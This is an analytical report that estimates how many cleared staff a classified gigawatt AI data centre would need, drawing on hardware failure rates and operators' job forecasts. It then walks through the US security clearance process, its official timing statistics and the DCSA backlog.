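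Ardestani and colleagues' site held 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and its power came to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, networking and everything else. At that rate, a gigawatt supports about 550,000 chips. Other chips and cooling systems might need 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would support roughly 500,000 to 670,000.

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, repeats these figures. They are useful for comparison, but there is newer data.

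Salpekar and colleagues report that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Each server probably held eight chips, the usual design for that generation. The paper also reports that Meta's production data showed a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, on 100,000 chips.

The bigger job had about three times as many chips but nearly nine times as many failures, so having more parts explains only some of the increase. Newer hardware or the extra network between buildings might explain the rest. Lablup's own data show 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That rate falls between Meta's two, though 17 events are too few for a reliable estimate.

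| Cluster | Failures per 1,000 chips a day | Failures a day at 550,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 0.29 | 158 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 0.47 | 260 |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 0.61 | 337 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | 0.80 | 440 |

#### Which failures need a pair of hands

Most of these figures count interruptions to a training job, and many interruptions end without anyone entering the hall. Lablup lists remedies for the chip errors in its cluster, such as restarting the program, resetting the chip or rebooting the machine, which an engineer or an automatic system can usually do over the network.

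Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of the interruptions on 32,000 chips to hardware-related causes, but not all of those needed a technician. They attribute about 60 percent to a physical part, such as memory, a chip, a drive or a network cable. Some of those were software problems, since faulty firmware caused an increasing number of the drive failures. Another 37 interruptions, from corrupted data and similar numerical faults, came from seven machines. One faulty machine can interrupt a job many times before somebody identifies it.

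*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites estimates that restarting on the same hardware was enough for 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and 73 percent in a study of 256 chips. The remaining 77 and 27 percent needed a reset, a repair or a replacement. Resets don't require a visit, so the share that needed someone on site must be lower in both cases.

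Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe what happens to a sick machine at Google:

1. The monitoring system takes the machine out of service.
2. A set of stress tests runs for many hours.
3. If the machine fails them, software picks out the likely culprit from more than 100 replaceable parts.
4. A technician carries out the recommended repair. For a processor fault, the technician first removes the part and plugs it back in, then tries a new part, and finally replaces the motherboard.
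5. The machine goes back to testing. If it fails again, the process repeats, and after enough failed attempts an expert takes over.

A technician can fix many faults by reseating a single part. Others take several visits, separated by hours of testing that leave the technician free for other work. The time a machine spends out of service is therefore a poor measure of the labour needed to repair it.

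Published measurements of hands-on repair time are scarce. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) presents a simulator that two Meta engineers and an academic built to study cluster failures. It uses a default of two days for a manual repair and assumes that automation can handle most cases. But the paper describes these settings as hypothetical, and the two days are the time a server is unavailable, not the hands-on time. The labour times in the next table are guesses. They include fetching the part, repeat visits and the paperwork for removing equipment from a classified hall.

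| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | 550,000 | 670,000 |
| Failures per 1,000 chips a day | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Failures a day | 145 | 275 | 536 |
| Share that needs hands | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Physical repairs a day | 36 | 138 | 402 |
| Technician hours per repair | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Employees needed at 1,800 hours | 7 | 56 | 326 |

Multiplying several uncertain numbers gives a wide range, from 7 to 326 people, but the middle looks plausible. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month. If "hardware" here means servers with eight chips each, a gigawatt cluster would have about 45 to 115 hardware failures a day, slightly below the central estimate of 138 repairs a day.

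Network cables don't need a separate line because Salpekar and colleagues already include switch and cable faults in their total. At their rate, a gigawatt cluster would have about eight of these faults a day. Borrill's *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a higher rate from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of server links fail each month. With one link per chip, that would be about ten failures a day.

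Keeping two technicians in each of eight buildings takes 78 people, which is more than repairs need in the low and central cases, so the failure rate determines the size of the workforce only in the high case. Hall staff also have plenty of other work. At 36 chips per rack, as in Ardestani and colleagues' design, 550,000 chips fill about 15,000 racks, and replacing them all over four years would mean removing and installing ten racks a day.

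### What operators expect to employ

According to Epoch AI, two AI sites already have more than a gigawatt of computing equipment: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Companies and local officials have published job numbers for several sites of this size. Almost all are forecasts or contract terms, so they show what operators planned or promised, not how many people actually worked there.

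Job figures for Abilene are far apart. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the developers had guaranteed the city at least 57 full-time jobs, and that the local development corporation expected 100 from the first phase. That phase was 200 megawatts, so the same ratio would give 500 jobs at a gigawatt.

Oracle (2025) then put the figure at nearly 1,700 onsite jobs in a September fact sheet, including jobs from a planned 600-megawatt expansion nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg reporter's correction that Oracle and OpenAI were not going ahead with the expansion lease, so the 1,700 figure is out of date. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) puts the number of permanent jobs at about 300.

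The guaranteed minimum is the least useful of these numbers, because a developer can lose its tax break if it misses a job target and so has a strong incentive to agree to a low one. Cobler and Keemahill's (2026) Texas Tribune investigation, *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found that 53 tax agreements covering 34 data centres guaranteed 465 jobs altogether, or fewer than 14 per data centre. Roughly half the agreements had no job requirement.

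Oracle has the opposite incentive when it talks to the public, because it wants local people to welcome its sites. Oracle (2026) says that a site using around a gigawatt will need "more than 1,000 permanent employees" on average. In *Project Jupiter*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, expects about 1,500 long-term jobs at the company's campus of that name in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, nearly double the 775 that the incentive agreement requires. Pitcock also confirms that Oracle had not filled any of these jobs by July 2026 and would start hiring in 2027.

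Project Jupiter's builders had predicted up to 750 permanent jobs before Oracle doubled the figure. In the Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*, a company spokesperson said that AI operations need "a much larger team" for the electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment. That's a reasonable explanation, but the site is also unusually large. Its permit applications describe 2.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, and an onsite power station needs its own operators.

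*How many jobs do data centers create?*, Skinner's (2026) Newsweek survey of several big projects, gives lower figures from other companies. Meta expects more than 300 people to run its El Paso data centre. Microsoft promises only "hundreds" of long-term roles in Pecos, Texas, for a project that will add 2 gigawatts to the company's capacity. *AWS Project Rainier*, a trade profile by Jain, lists more than 1,000 jobs in the first phase of Amazon's New Carlisle campus and another 1,100 in the second, for a planned 2.2 gigawatts.

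| Site | Power | Permanent jobs | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, TX (Oracle) | 824 MW of computing equipment | About 300 | Up to 9,000 |
| Doña Ana County, NM (Oracle) | 2.8 GW of planned generation | About 1,500 | About 4,000 expected |
| Shackelford County, TX (Oracle) | Not given | More than 1,600 | 5,000 |
| New Carlisle, IN (Amazon) | 2.2 GW planned | More than 2,100 | Not given |
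| Pecos, TX (Microsoft) | 2 GW planned | "Hundreds" | More than 6,000 |
| El Paso, TX (Meta) | Not given | More than 300 | More than 4,000 |

Scaled to one gigawatt, staffing is about 360 people at Abilene, 540 at Doña Ana and 950 at New Carlisle. The Doña Ana figure would be higher if the campus draws less power than its turbines can generate. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes the industry's expansion, calculated 1.12 new jobs per megawatt in Virginia, or about 1,100 per gigawatt. It meant this as a criticism, and it used employment in a whole industry category that is probably broader than data centres. Even so, its estimate is close to Oracle's own.

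Some of the counts seem to include guards and contractors, while others may cover only the operator's employees. A classified cluster probably needs somewhat more people than a commercial one of the same size, because it can't leave its software and network work to engineers outside the site.

### Service engineers and other regular visitors

NPSA points out that data centre operators often have few of their own staff on site, and that customers' engineers and outside contractors work alongside them. The makers of the chips, storage and network equipment also send people. IBM found that many of its hardware failures needed a vendor repair.

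Some of these visitors need broad access. The Lablup cluster had a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 machines were working together, so tests on two to four machines missed it. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean office and the storage company VAST Data, shared the monitoring data to find the cause. At a classified site, engineers from both suppliers would need clearances to do the same, and their employers would have to be cleared too.

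The central estimate includes 40 engineers from equipment makers (range 10 to 100), all working in the inner zones. It also includes 60 regular contractors for chillers, generators and building maintenance (range 20 to 150). These are guesses at how many named people the firms would keep available. A supplier that sent a different engineer every time would need many more clearances for the same service.

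### The construction crew

Building a computing site takes far more people than running one. Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, reports nearly 20 million hours of work at the Abilene site by June 2026, with up to 9,000 workers at once. A permanent staff of 1,000 would take about 11 years to work that many hours. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, says Oracle's campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin will each need about 4,000 builders.

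Construction workers generally don't need clearances. If they all did, they would far outnumber every other group in this section. An empty building contains no classified information, so the main worry is that somebody will hide a listening device or leave a weakness in the walls. The US intelligence agencies' technical specifications for secure facilities address this mostly through nationality requirements and supervision. Inside the United States, a US company can generally do the building work with citizens or "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents, but citizens must install the intrusion alarms. A construction security plan sets out how the site will check workers and materials.

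The nationality rule excludes workers with temporary visas, so it could still be a problem for a contractor that has to find several thousand electricians and pipefitters quickly. The customer would also have to decide how much of the campus the specifications cover. If they applied only to the halls and control rooms, the contractor could hire more freely for the power station and the offices.

Staffing is harder when a site opens in stages. Oracle had one Abilene building running in September 2025 while more than 6,000 people a day were building the other seven. At a classified site, a fence would have to separate the running building from the construction, and cleared staff would have to watch anyone who crossed it to connect power, cooling or network lines. One watcher for every 50 workers would mean about 100 temporary cleared jobs for a crew of 5,000. The same problem returns whenever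 the owner replaces a whole generation of chips, because by then the halls hold classified data and an uncleared installation crew can't enter freely.

### Low, central and high headcounts

The next table estimates the number of employees in each of the four zones. Each entry adds the staff for round-the-clock posts, at 4.87 employees per post, to the people who work ordinary days, and rounds the result to the nearest ten. The central case assumes eight large buildings with five hall posts in each. The low and central totals are set close to operators' forecasts of staff per gigawatt at commercial sites, so those forecasts are not independent support for them. The high total is well above the forecasts to allow for more buildings, more repairs and the work that commercial sites leave to engineers elsewhere.

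| Zone | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and management networks | 50 (5 posts, 25 day staff) | 150 (16 posts, 70 day staff) | 250 (25 posts, 130 day staff) |
| Server halls | 100 (12 posts, 40 day staff) | 350 (40 posts, 155 day staff) | 550 (80 posts, 160 day staff) |
| Power and cooling plant | 90 (12 posts, 30 day staff) | 300 (36 posts, 125 day staff) | 400 (55 posts, 130 day staff) |
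| Outer perimeter | 60 (10 posts, 10 day staff) | 200 (28 posts, 65 day staff) | 300 (45 posts, 80 day staff) |
| Site staff in total | 300 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Adding the regular visitors and applying each rule gives the number of cleared people that one gigawatt cluster needs at any time. Under the escort rule, each escort watches four people in the low case, two in the central case and one in the high case.

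| Rule | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 330 | 1,100 | 1,750 |
| Clear the inner zones | 160 | 540 | 900 |
| Clear a core and escort the rest | 80 | 350 | 900 |

The table leaves out builders, temporary watchers and anyone the operator hires to cover future departures. It also counts all clearances equally, although a Secret clearance is much easier to get than a TS/SCI with a polygraph. A customer could make the site easier to staff with the same headcount by requiring the higher level only for jobs with access to the weights.

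Clearing only the people who work in the inner zones, instead of everyone, roughly halves the number of clearances in every case, as long as the architect can keep the plant out of the halls. The escort rule saves about 190 more clearances in the central case, but the site must pay about 195 escorts on top of its normal staff. In the high case, the rule saves no clearances and adds 650 people to the payroll. A vendor short of cleared people would probably do better to clear its regular hall technicians and use escorts only for occasional visitors.

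## Getting one engineer cleared, step by step

Suppose a cloud vendor hires a technician to repair servers in a Top Secret region. The technician is a US citizen who has never held a clearance, and the customer requires SCI access and a polygraph. Before the first shift, the technician must fill in a long questionnaire, give fingerprints, and wait for an investigation and a clearance decision. The customer must then approve the SCI access, run the polygraph, and brief the technician into the programme.

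In September 2026 ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest average times for contractors, in days:

| Initial clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months and a Secret clearance about six and a half. These times run only to the eligibility decision and exclude the SCI nomination, the polygraph and the briefing. At both levels, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation.

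### The offer and the questionnaire

The vendor's facility security officer opens the case once the technician accepts a written offer. The officer first looks for an earlier clearance on file, perhaps from military service. If there is none, the officer checks proof of citizenship, requests the clearance level the job requires, and gives the technician access to the online application.

On the main form, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the technician lists homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health history, often going back seven or ten years. Officials at five agencies told GAO that people typically need 3 to 10 days to complete the application. Correcting and resubmitting it takes another 2 to 5 days.

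DCSA officials told GAO that they find errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development put their figure at 50 percent.

The investigating agency rejects some cases because of mistakes the sponsor missed. The Performance Accountability Council put the rejection rate at 2.9 percent for April to June 2026, against a target of 1 percent. Rejected cases took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Common causes of rejection were incomplete packages, missing fingerprints and requests for the wrong level of investigation.

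The vendor can prevent many of these errors. Its security officer may review the form for completeness, although the company can't use the answers for anything else. The officer can also tell the technician in advance to gather old addresses, former supervisors' names, travel dates and paperwork on any debts. Avoiding a rejection saves less than two weeks of an eight-month process, but the vendor has little control over the rest of it.

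A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is replacing the SF-86. The government collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, and DCSA began with cleared people who were updating their answers after five years. It plans to use the new form for all vetting by September 2027, so a technician who applies before then will probably get the old one.

### Fingerprints and the interim decision

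The FBI uses the technician's fingerprints to search its criminal records. The vendor should send them with the questionnaire, because a case without prints can be sent straight back. Some people have to give their prints more than once, which the council blames partly on poor links between fingerprint and investigation records.

DCSA may then grant an interim clearance while the full investigation continues. It bases this decision on partial evidence, such as a clean form, the fingerprint results and a few quick checks that tend to reveal serious problems. If investigators later find something worrying, the government can withdraw the interim clearance.

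About 80 percent of people going through vetting across the government can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Between April and June 2026, the average wait for that decision was 24 days for the high tier and 11 for the moderate tier.

Those figures are a poor guide to the technician's chances. Only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and a preliminary decision to let someone start work doesn't necessarily let them see classified information. The total also includes low-risk jobs at the Department of Agriculture. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, notes that DCSA could publish how many contractors get interim clearances and how long they wait, and urges it to do so.

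An interim Secret clearance could get a technician into a Secret region months early, if the customer accepts it. An interim Top Secret clearance doesn't normally give access to SCI compartments, so it wouldn't be enough for this job.

### The investigation

DCSA investigators compare the technician's answers with credit reports, court and police records, and the files of the FBI and other agencies. They contact employers and schools. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the technician and people who know them.

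The investigation depends on replies from other organisations, and a backlog of FBI name checks used to hold up many cases. At the March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), an advisory committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work in industry, Donna McLeod, a senior adviser at DCSA, described work with the FBI to reduce the backlog. She also said new investigative standards had shortened some cases.

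DCSA is also trying to speed up background checks with AI. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. The "hours" in the title presumably refer to particular tasks, since a contractor's Top Secret investigation still averaged more than three months in September.

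Henderson lists financial problems, foreign involvement, criminal conduct and substance abuse as issues that can make a case take far longer than average. An investigator who finds an unpaid debt, for example, has to learn how it arose and whether the person is paying it off. If the person has a close relative abroad, the investigator has to ask what the relative does and how often the two talk.

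The vendor can't investigate these matters itself or move the case up the queue, but it can remind the technician to return calls and report a change of address, and make sure its managers answer investigators promptly.

### The decision

DCSA's adjudicators apply 13 national guidelines and weigh the whole of a person's history, so a single problem doesn't usually settle the outcome. The following problems often cause trouble:

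- **Debts.** A person who is short of money may be easier to bribe or pressure. Adjudicators are much more forgiving of someone who fell behind after losing a job and is now repaying than of someone who has ignored tax bills for years.
- **Foreign ties.** These include relatives abroad, foreign property and business interests. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could use them to put pressure on the applicant, which depends partly on the country. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.
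- **Drug use.** Current illegal use is a serious obstacle, while past use counts for less as time passes. Adjudicators follow federal law, even in states that allow cannabis.
- **False answers.** Hiding an old arrest can do more damage than the arrest itself.

A vendor can explain these rules to candidates before they resign from another job. Someone with debts can then start a repayment plan and keep the records, which gives the adjudicator favourable evidence to consider.

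Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The rate for first-time applicants may be somewhat lower, because people being reinvestigated have already passed once. The figure also excludes people who never applied because they expected to fail. Even so, a vendor that chooses its candidates sensibly should worry more about delay than refusal.

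If DCSA intends to refuse a clearance, it prepares a statement of reasons. Russell-Hunter's office, which is independent of DCSA, checks these statements before they go out. In one year it reviewed 1,024 of them and rejected 90 for factual or legal errors. It completes 95 percent of its reviews in under 45 days.

The technician can then answer the statement and ask for a hearing, with the right to cross-examine witnesses, before the government finally refuses the clearance. Contractors' employees have had this protection since 1960, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Green v. McElroy* ended a much less fair system. The vendor can help by keeping the job open and letting a supervisor testify, but a contested case may take many more months.

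Hearings probably don't account for most of the 126 days. In March, McLeod said DCSA had been finishing old investigations faster and passing them to the adjudicators, who had about 12,000 contractor cases waiting at the time. The adjudicators were also handling incident reports and problems involving people already cleared. McLeod expected a significant improvement in the next quarter, but the September figures didn't show one.

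### From eligible to inside the compartment

After a favourable decision, the technician is eligible for a Top Secret clearance but still can't work in the server hall. The vendor has to ask its government customer to nominate the technician for SCI access. The customer confirms that the job requires this access, and the responsible agency or military department checks the file and approves the nomination. The technician then attends a briefing on the compartment's rules, called an indoctrination, and signs a non-disclosure agreement.

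Contractors have complained about this stage since at least May 2025, when LaToya Coleman, who represents industry on clearance matters, told NISPPAC (2025) that contractors could not give SCI briefings for some of the military departments. This delayed getting people into programmes, so she asked the Defense Department to let contractors give more of the briefings and to review the nomination process. She raised the problem again in March 2026 and said nothing had been resolved. The NISPPAC minutes, certified that June, still listed her request as open.

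Jeff Spinnanger, who answered for the department, thought there had been more progress than that. He said the rules already allow military departments to delegate the job to contractors, but also let each organisation decide how to manage its own risk, so he was reluctant to impose delegation on everybody. He hoped instead to expand a pilot in one part of the Air Force that had cut SCI processing time by 60 to 80 percent. Spinnanger called the delay "not a security process, it's an administrative one". The pilot supports him, since such a large reduction would be hard to achieve if most of the time were spent judging people. He didn't give the processing times in days, so they can't be added to the 243.

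The technician also has to take the customer's polygraph, and some agencies require a psychological or medical examination. The vendor can't give or schedule the polygraph without the agency. If the vendor has a site that doesn't require a polygraph, the technician can work there while waiting.

Vetting for a job at an intelligence agency takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the intelligence community's careers website. That estimate is for people joining the government, so it may not hold for a vendor technician. But it covers a process that can include a polygraph, and it suggests that a vendor would be unwise to plan on eight months.

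A new site can add another delay, because the government must approve the secure rooms as well as the people. Industry representatives told NISPPAC in March that a backlog at a single accrediting organisation had stretched room approval to 12 to 18 months. An engineer hired early could therefore be cleared before the rooms are approved.

### Why official times disagree

Official averages for the time a Top Secret clearance took in the same year include both 67 days and 243 days. These figures cover different people, cases and parts of the process. The table's government-wide figures use the Performance Accountability Council's high and moderate tiers, which also cover some public trust jobs.

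| Period | Whose cases | Cases counted | What was timed | Top Secret or high tier | Secret or moderate tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported September 2026 | Contractors | All | Whole process | 243 days | 197 days |
| October–December 2025 | Contractors | Fastest 90% | Whole process | 227 days | 156 days |
| October–December 2025 | Whole government | Fastest 90% | Whole process | 205 days | 92 days |
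| April–June 2026 | Whole government | All | Investigation only | 82 days | 57 days |
| April–June 2026 | Whole government | Fastest 90% | Investigation only | 67 days | 49 days |

In late 2025, contractors waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for a Top Secret clearance and 64 days longer for a Secret one, by the same measure. Henderson notes that the government-wide average includes very many military recruits. Most recruits need only a Secret clearance and are too young to have much history to investigate, which would explain why the gap is so much wider at that level. The contractor figures are therefore the better ones for a vendor to use.

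**The fastest 90 percent.** Congress established this measure in 2004, and agencies used it for two decades. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which can make a big difference to the average. For high-tier investigations in April to June 2026, the average for the omitted cases was:

(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = about 217 days

The investigation alone took these people an average of seven months, and the old measure excluded their cases. The Performance Accountability Council switched to counting all cases that quarter, and DCSA has done the same for contractors.

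The switch makes it hard to tell how much contractor times really changed during 2026. For Top Secret, the average investigation fell from 140 days under the old measure to 97 under the new one. Adding the slowest cases should have raised the average, so investigations must have become substantially faster. Adjudication rose from 68 days to 126. Some of that increase came from counting the slow cases, and the published averages don't show how much, if any, came from a real slowdown.

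The council's main report covers investigations in the most detail, and they are the phase DCSA has improved most. A headline that investigations take 67 days can be accurate but of little use to an employer, who has to wait for the clearance decision.

Sometimes the definitions don't explain the difference between two published figures. The council's main report for April to June 2026 gives 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of high-tier investigations and 49 days for the fastest 90 percent of moderate-tier ones. Its supplementary report for the same quarter gives 60 and 40 days.

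Even a correct average is of little use to the technician. Henderson gives the example of one applicant who is cleared in 90 days and another who waits 300 because of problems in their background. He wants DCSA to publish the full spread of contractor times every month, so that applicants and employers can see how common long waits are.

### The audit of the clearance data

GAO's December 2025 audit gave a more basic reason to doubt the official times. GAO examined data from April to June 2024 for seven agencies, which together report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. It compared 305 statistics that ODNI used for oversight with its own calculations from the agencies' records of individual cases.

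GAO found that 118 of the statistics were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete, a combined 63 percent. The timeliness data were worse, with 36 of the 42 statistics (86 percent) inaccurate. GAO counted even a 1 percent discrepancy as inaccurate, but about a third of the 42 were off by 20 percent or more.

A single mistake at DCSA accounted for 30 of the 36. ODNI had told agencies to remove the slowest tenth of cases, measured from start to finish, and calculate the average for every phase from the rest. DCSA also removed the slowest tenth within each phase, so a case with a very slow investigation could be left out of the investigation average but still count towards the adjudication average.

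This made every phase look shorter than it was. The General Services Administration's average initiation time was calculated as 28 days instead of 36. ODNI also wrongly concluded that the Defense Department had met a target for contractors. DCSA made the mistake from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and it affected the timing data for 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. The errors also appeared in the Performance Accountability Council's public reports.

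The audit is limited because GAO didn't choose the seven agencies as a statistical sample and couldn't check whether the case records were right. It could only check whether the summaries matched the records, so there may be further errors it didn't find.

DCSA says it corrected its method from the start of fiscal 2025. The contractor figures from September 2026 include all cases, so this mistake can't affect them. They should also cover more of the applicant's time. ODNI's old definition of initiation left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting the form, but ODNI planned to include those days from fiscal 2026.

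### Hiring someone who is already cleared

The quickest way to fill the post is to hire someone whose clearance another employer has already sponsored. Under reciprocity, which newer documents call transfer of trust, the new organisation accepts the earlier decision. For moves within the Defense Department at the same level or a lower one, DCSA takes one to two days on average.

Much less is known about how well this works elsewhere. The council doesn't yet have reliable figures for the rest of the government, and GAO found in 2024 that ODNI couldn't tell how often agencies accepted each other's clearances. The intelligence agencies warn applicants on their website that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. ODNI is developing a system called TORIS to help these agencies share vetting records, but in March 2026 it had no timetable to announce.

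Under the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, a previously cleared person who has been away from government work for more than five years has to go through initial vetting again. A former Navy electrician who left the service six years ago may therefore face the full wait, even with ideal skills for a data centre.

Someone already working in a cleared job can still be delayed, because the automated checks that continue after a clearance is granted may raise an alert, and an unresolved alert can stop a move to a new contract. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that Coleman asked DCSA for expected processing times and wanted it to involve facility security officers in resolving alerts. The officer usually knows how to reach the employee and how urgently the new project needs that person. A vendor can ask a candidate about open issues before making an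 offer, but the candidate may not know about them.

Reciprocity covers the clearance but not everything else the job requires. The new customer still has to approve SCI access and arrange a briefing, and may require a different polygraph. The fastest hire is therefore someone who already works for the same customer, has access to the same compartments, and has a recent polygraph of the required type.

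## Planning around the clearance backlog and its costs

When a vendor can't find enough people with clearances, it has to sponsor new applicants, who join a queue with others from across the federal government. The length of that queue has varied more than sevenfold since 2018. A vendor can do little to shorten it, but it can estimate how many new hires will be waiting at any time, what they will cost, and how early to start hiring.

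### How the queue forms

Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, connects the number of open cases with the time each one takes:

open cases = cases arriving per day × days each takes

If 2,000 applications arrive every day and each takes 50 days, about 100,000 will be open at once. If each takes 100 days, about 200,000 will be open, even though no more people are applying. Little's law, which gives these figures, describes averages over a fairly stable period, so it is less exact when the queue is growing or shrinking quickly.

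Little's law gives an average investigation time that fits the official figures reasonably well. *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (Overbaugh, 2026), testimony to Congress by DCSA's acting director, reports 426,400 Secret-level, 142,800 Top Secret-level and 423,300 suitability investigations in fiscal 2025, or about 2,700 a day. Quarterly counts from the Performance Accountability Council for that year average 206,000 open cases, and dividing these by the daily rate gives about 76 days per case. The official averages for the last quarter were 68 days for moderate-tier investigations and 168 for high-tier ones. An overall average of 76 is plausible because most cases are below the high tier.

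A small gap between the number of cases arriving and the number finished can change the queue quickly. During fiscal 2025, the number of open cases fell from 259,000 to 162,000, a drop of 37 percent. If DCSA finished all 992,500 investigations on Overbaugh's list, about 895,000 new ones arrived, which would mean the agency finished only 11 percent more cases than it received. A hiring surge of similar size could make the queue grow back just as fast.

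### From 725,000 open cases to 98,000

The worst backlog followed the loss of a contractor. In 2014 OPM still ran most background investigations and relied heavily on the contractor USIS. The Justice Department had accused USIS of submitting hundreds of thousands of investigations without the full quality review it was paid to do, and that August the company disclosed a cyberattack. OPM let USIS's contracts expire in September. Other firms couldn't absorb the work quickly because new investigators need training and clearances of their own. In 2015 OPM also shut its online application system for several weeks, around the time its files were breached.

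The clearance backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018, according to Overbaugh. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), a senator recalled that a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average when the backlog was at its worst.

The backlog then fell for several years as the government hired more investigators, let them do more interviews by phone or video, and began replacing periodic reinvestigations with automated checks. In 2024 the senator described the backlog as a "steady state of about 200,000", but it was growing again, and DCSA had 291,200 open cases by September.

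According to a DCSA press release (2025), a review team examined this second rise and identified unnecessary demand as one of the problems. The online application system automatically ordered unneeded reinvestigations. Agencies requested investigations of people already being investigated at the same level or a higher one, and some investigations continued after DCSA no longer had grounds for them. The queue had fallen by 24 percent by late April 2025, as DCSA began to fix these problems.

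The table shows how long DCSA would need to finish the open cases if no new ones arrived and it worked at its fiscal 2025 pace. The comparison with 2018 is rough because the older count included more reinvestigations.

| Date | Open cases | Days of work |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 725,000 | 267 |
| September 2024 | 291,200 | 107 |
| January 2026 | 98,000 | 36 |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 or over 152,000 | 44 or 56 |

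Waiting times lag well behind the queue. The queue peaked in September 2024, but the government-wide average for a high-tier clearance kept rising, from 199 days at the end of 2024 to 220 days in July–September 2025. It dropped to 148 days only in January–March 2026. These averages use the old measure, which counts only the fastest 90 percent of cases. GAO told Congress in February 2026 that Top Secret times had lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

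The delay arises because the average includes only finished cases. As an agency works through a backlog, it completes many old cases, and their long waits push the average up. The number of open cases is therefore a better guide to next year's waits than the latest average. That number has risen since January 2026, which suggests longer waits for anyone applying in 2027.

### Two counts for one quarter

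The Performance Accountability Council published two counts of open cases for April to June 2026. Its main report gives 121,000, its supplementary report gives over 152,000, and neither explains the difference.

The larger number probably includes cases that don't involve new applicants. The supplementary report attributes much of the rise to follow-up investigations of alerts about people already cleared, which grew from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Adding 27,000 to 121,000 gives 148,000, and a few thousand cases of other kinds would make up the rest. The two counts for September 2024 differ similarly. DCSA had 291,200 cases in total, while the council counted 259,000 and says its figures since 2022 cover only initial cases.

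The supplementary report attributes the rise to alert follow-ups, but according to a footnote, its chart, too, covers only initial cases, which would exclude those follow-ups. Either the footnote is out of date or the two reports use counts from different days.

The main and supplementary figures for January to March agreed at about 101,000, so the supplementary report's jump from 98,000 to 152,000 may mix two ways of counting. In the main report, initial cases, which include a vendor's new hires, rose by about 20 percent, a much smaller increase, although the follow-ups still take up investigators' time.

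The council doesn't appear to have published a count for July to September. Its previous supplement gave a target of about 80,000 open cases by the end of that quarter, which would have required DCSA to remove a third of its queue in three months. DCSA had removed 53,000 cases in the last quarter of 2025, but demand was lower then. In September, DCSA officials told an industry meeting that demand for new investigations was still high, ClearanceJobs reported.

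### What shortened the queue

DCSA made most of its early progress by cutting unnecessary work. DCSA said one improvement to the online application system cut periodic reinvestigations by 54 percent and increased enrolments in continuous vetting. It also planned to send people's updated forms to the continuous vetting team without automatically ordering a reinvestigation. Managers dropped duplicate reviews of finished reports and reduced the time staff spent on duties other than casework. The agency also changed its forms so that applicants enter their schools and federal jobs in a standard format, which should eventually help it automate more than 520,000 record checks a year.

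Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in January–March 2025 and 73 in April–June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A reinvestigation can take a lot of fieldwork, but DCSA handles roughly 250,000 investigations a quarter, so on these figures the drop can explain only part of the improvement.

Falling demand may explain another part of the decline in the backlog. The federal workforce shrank in 2025, and agencies that are cutting staff usually send fewer new people for vetting. DCSA's reforms and the cuts happened at the same time, and nobody has published an estimate that separates their effects. If lower demand caused much of the decline, the backlog will be harder to control now that hiring has recovered.

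AI probably did little to shrink the queue, which reached its low in January 2026. In June, an official was still telling DiMolfetta that the agency was "trying to use AI" in its checks. AI tools might help with the current increase. DCSA's strategic plan also calls for making virtual interviews the default and routing cases by risk. Under the plan, a person still makes every trust decision.

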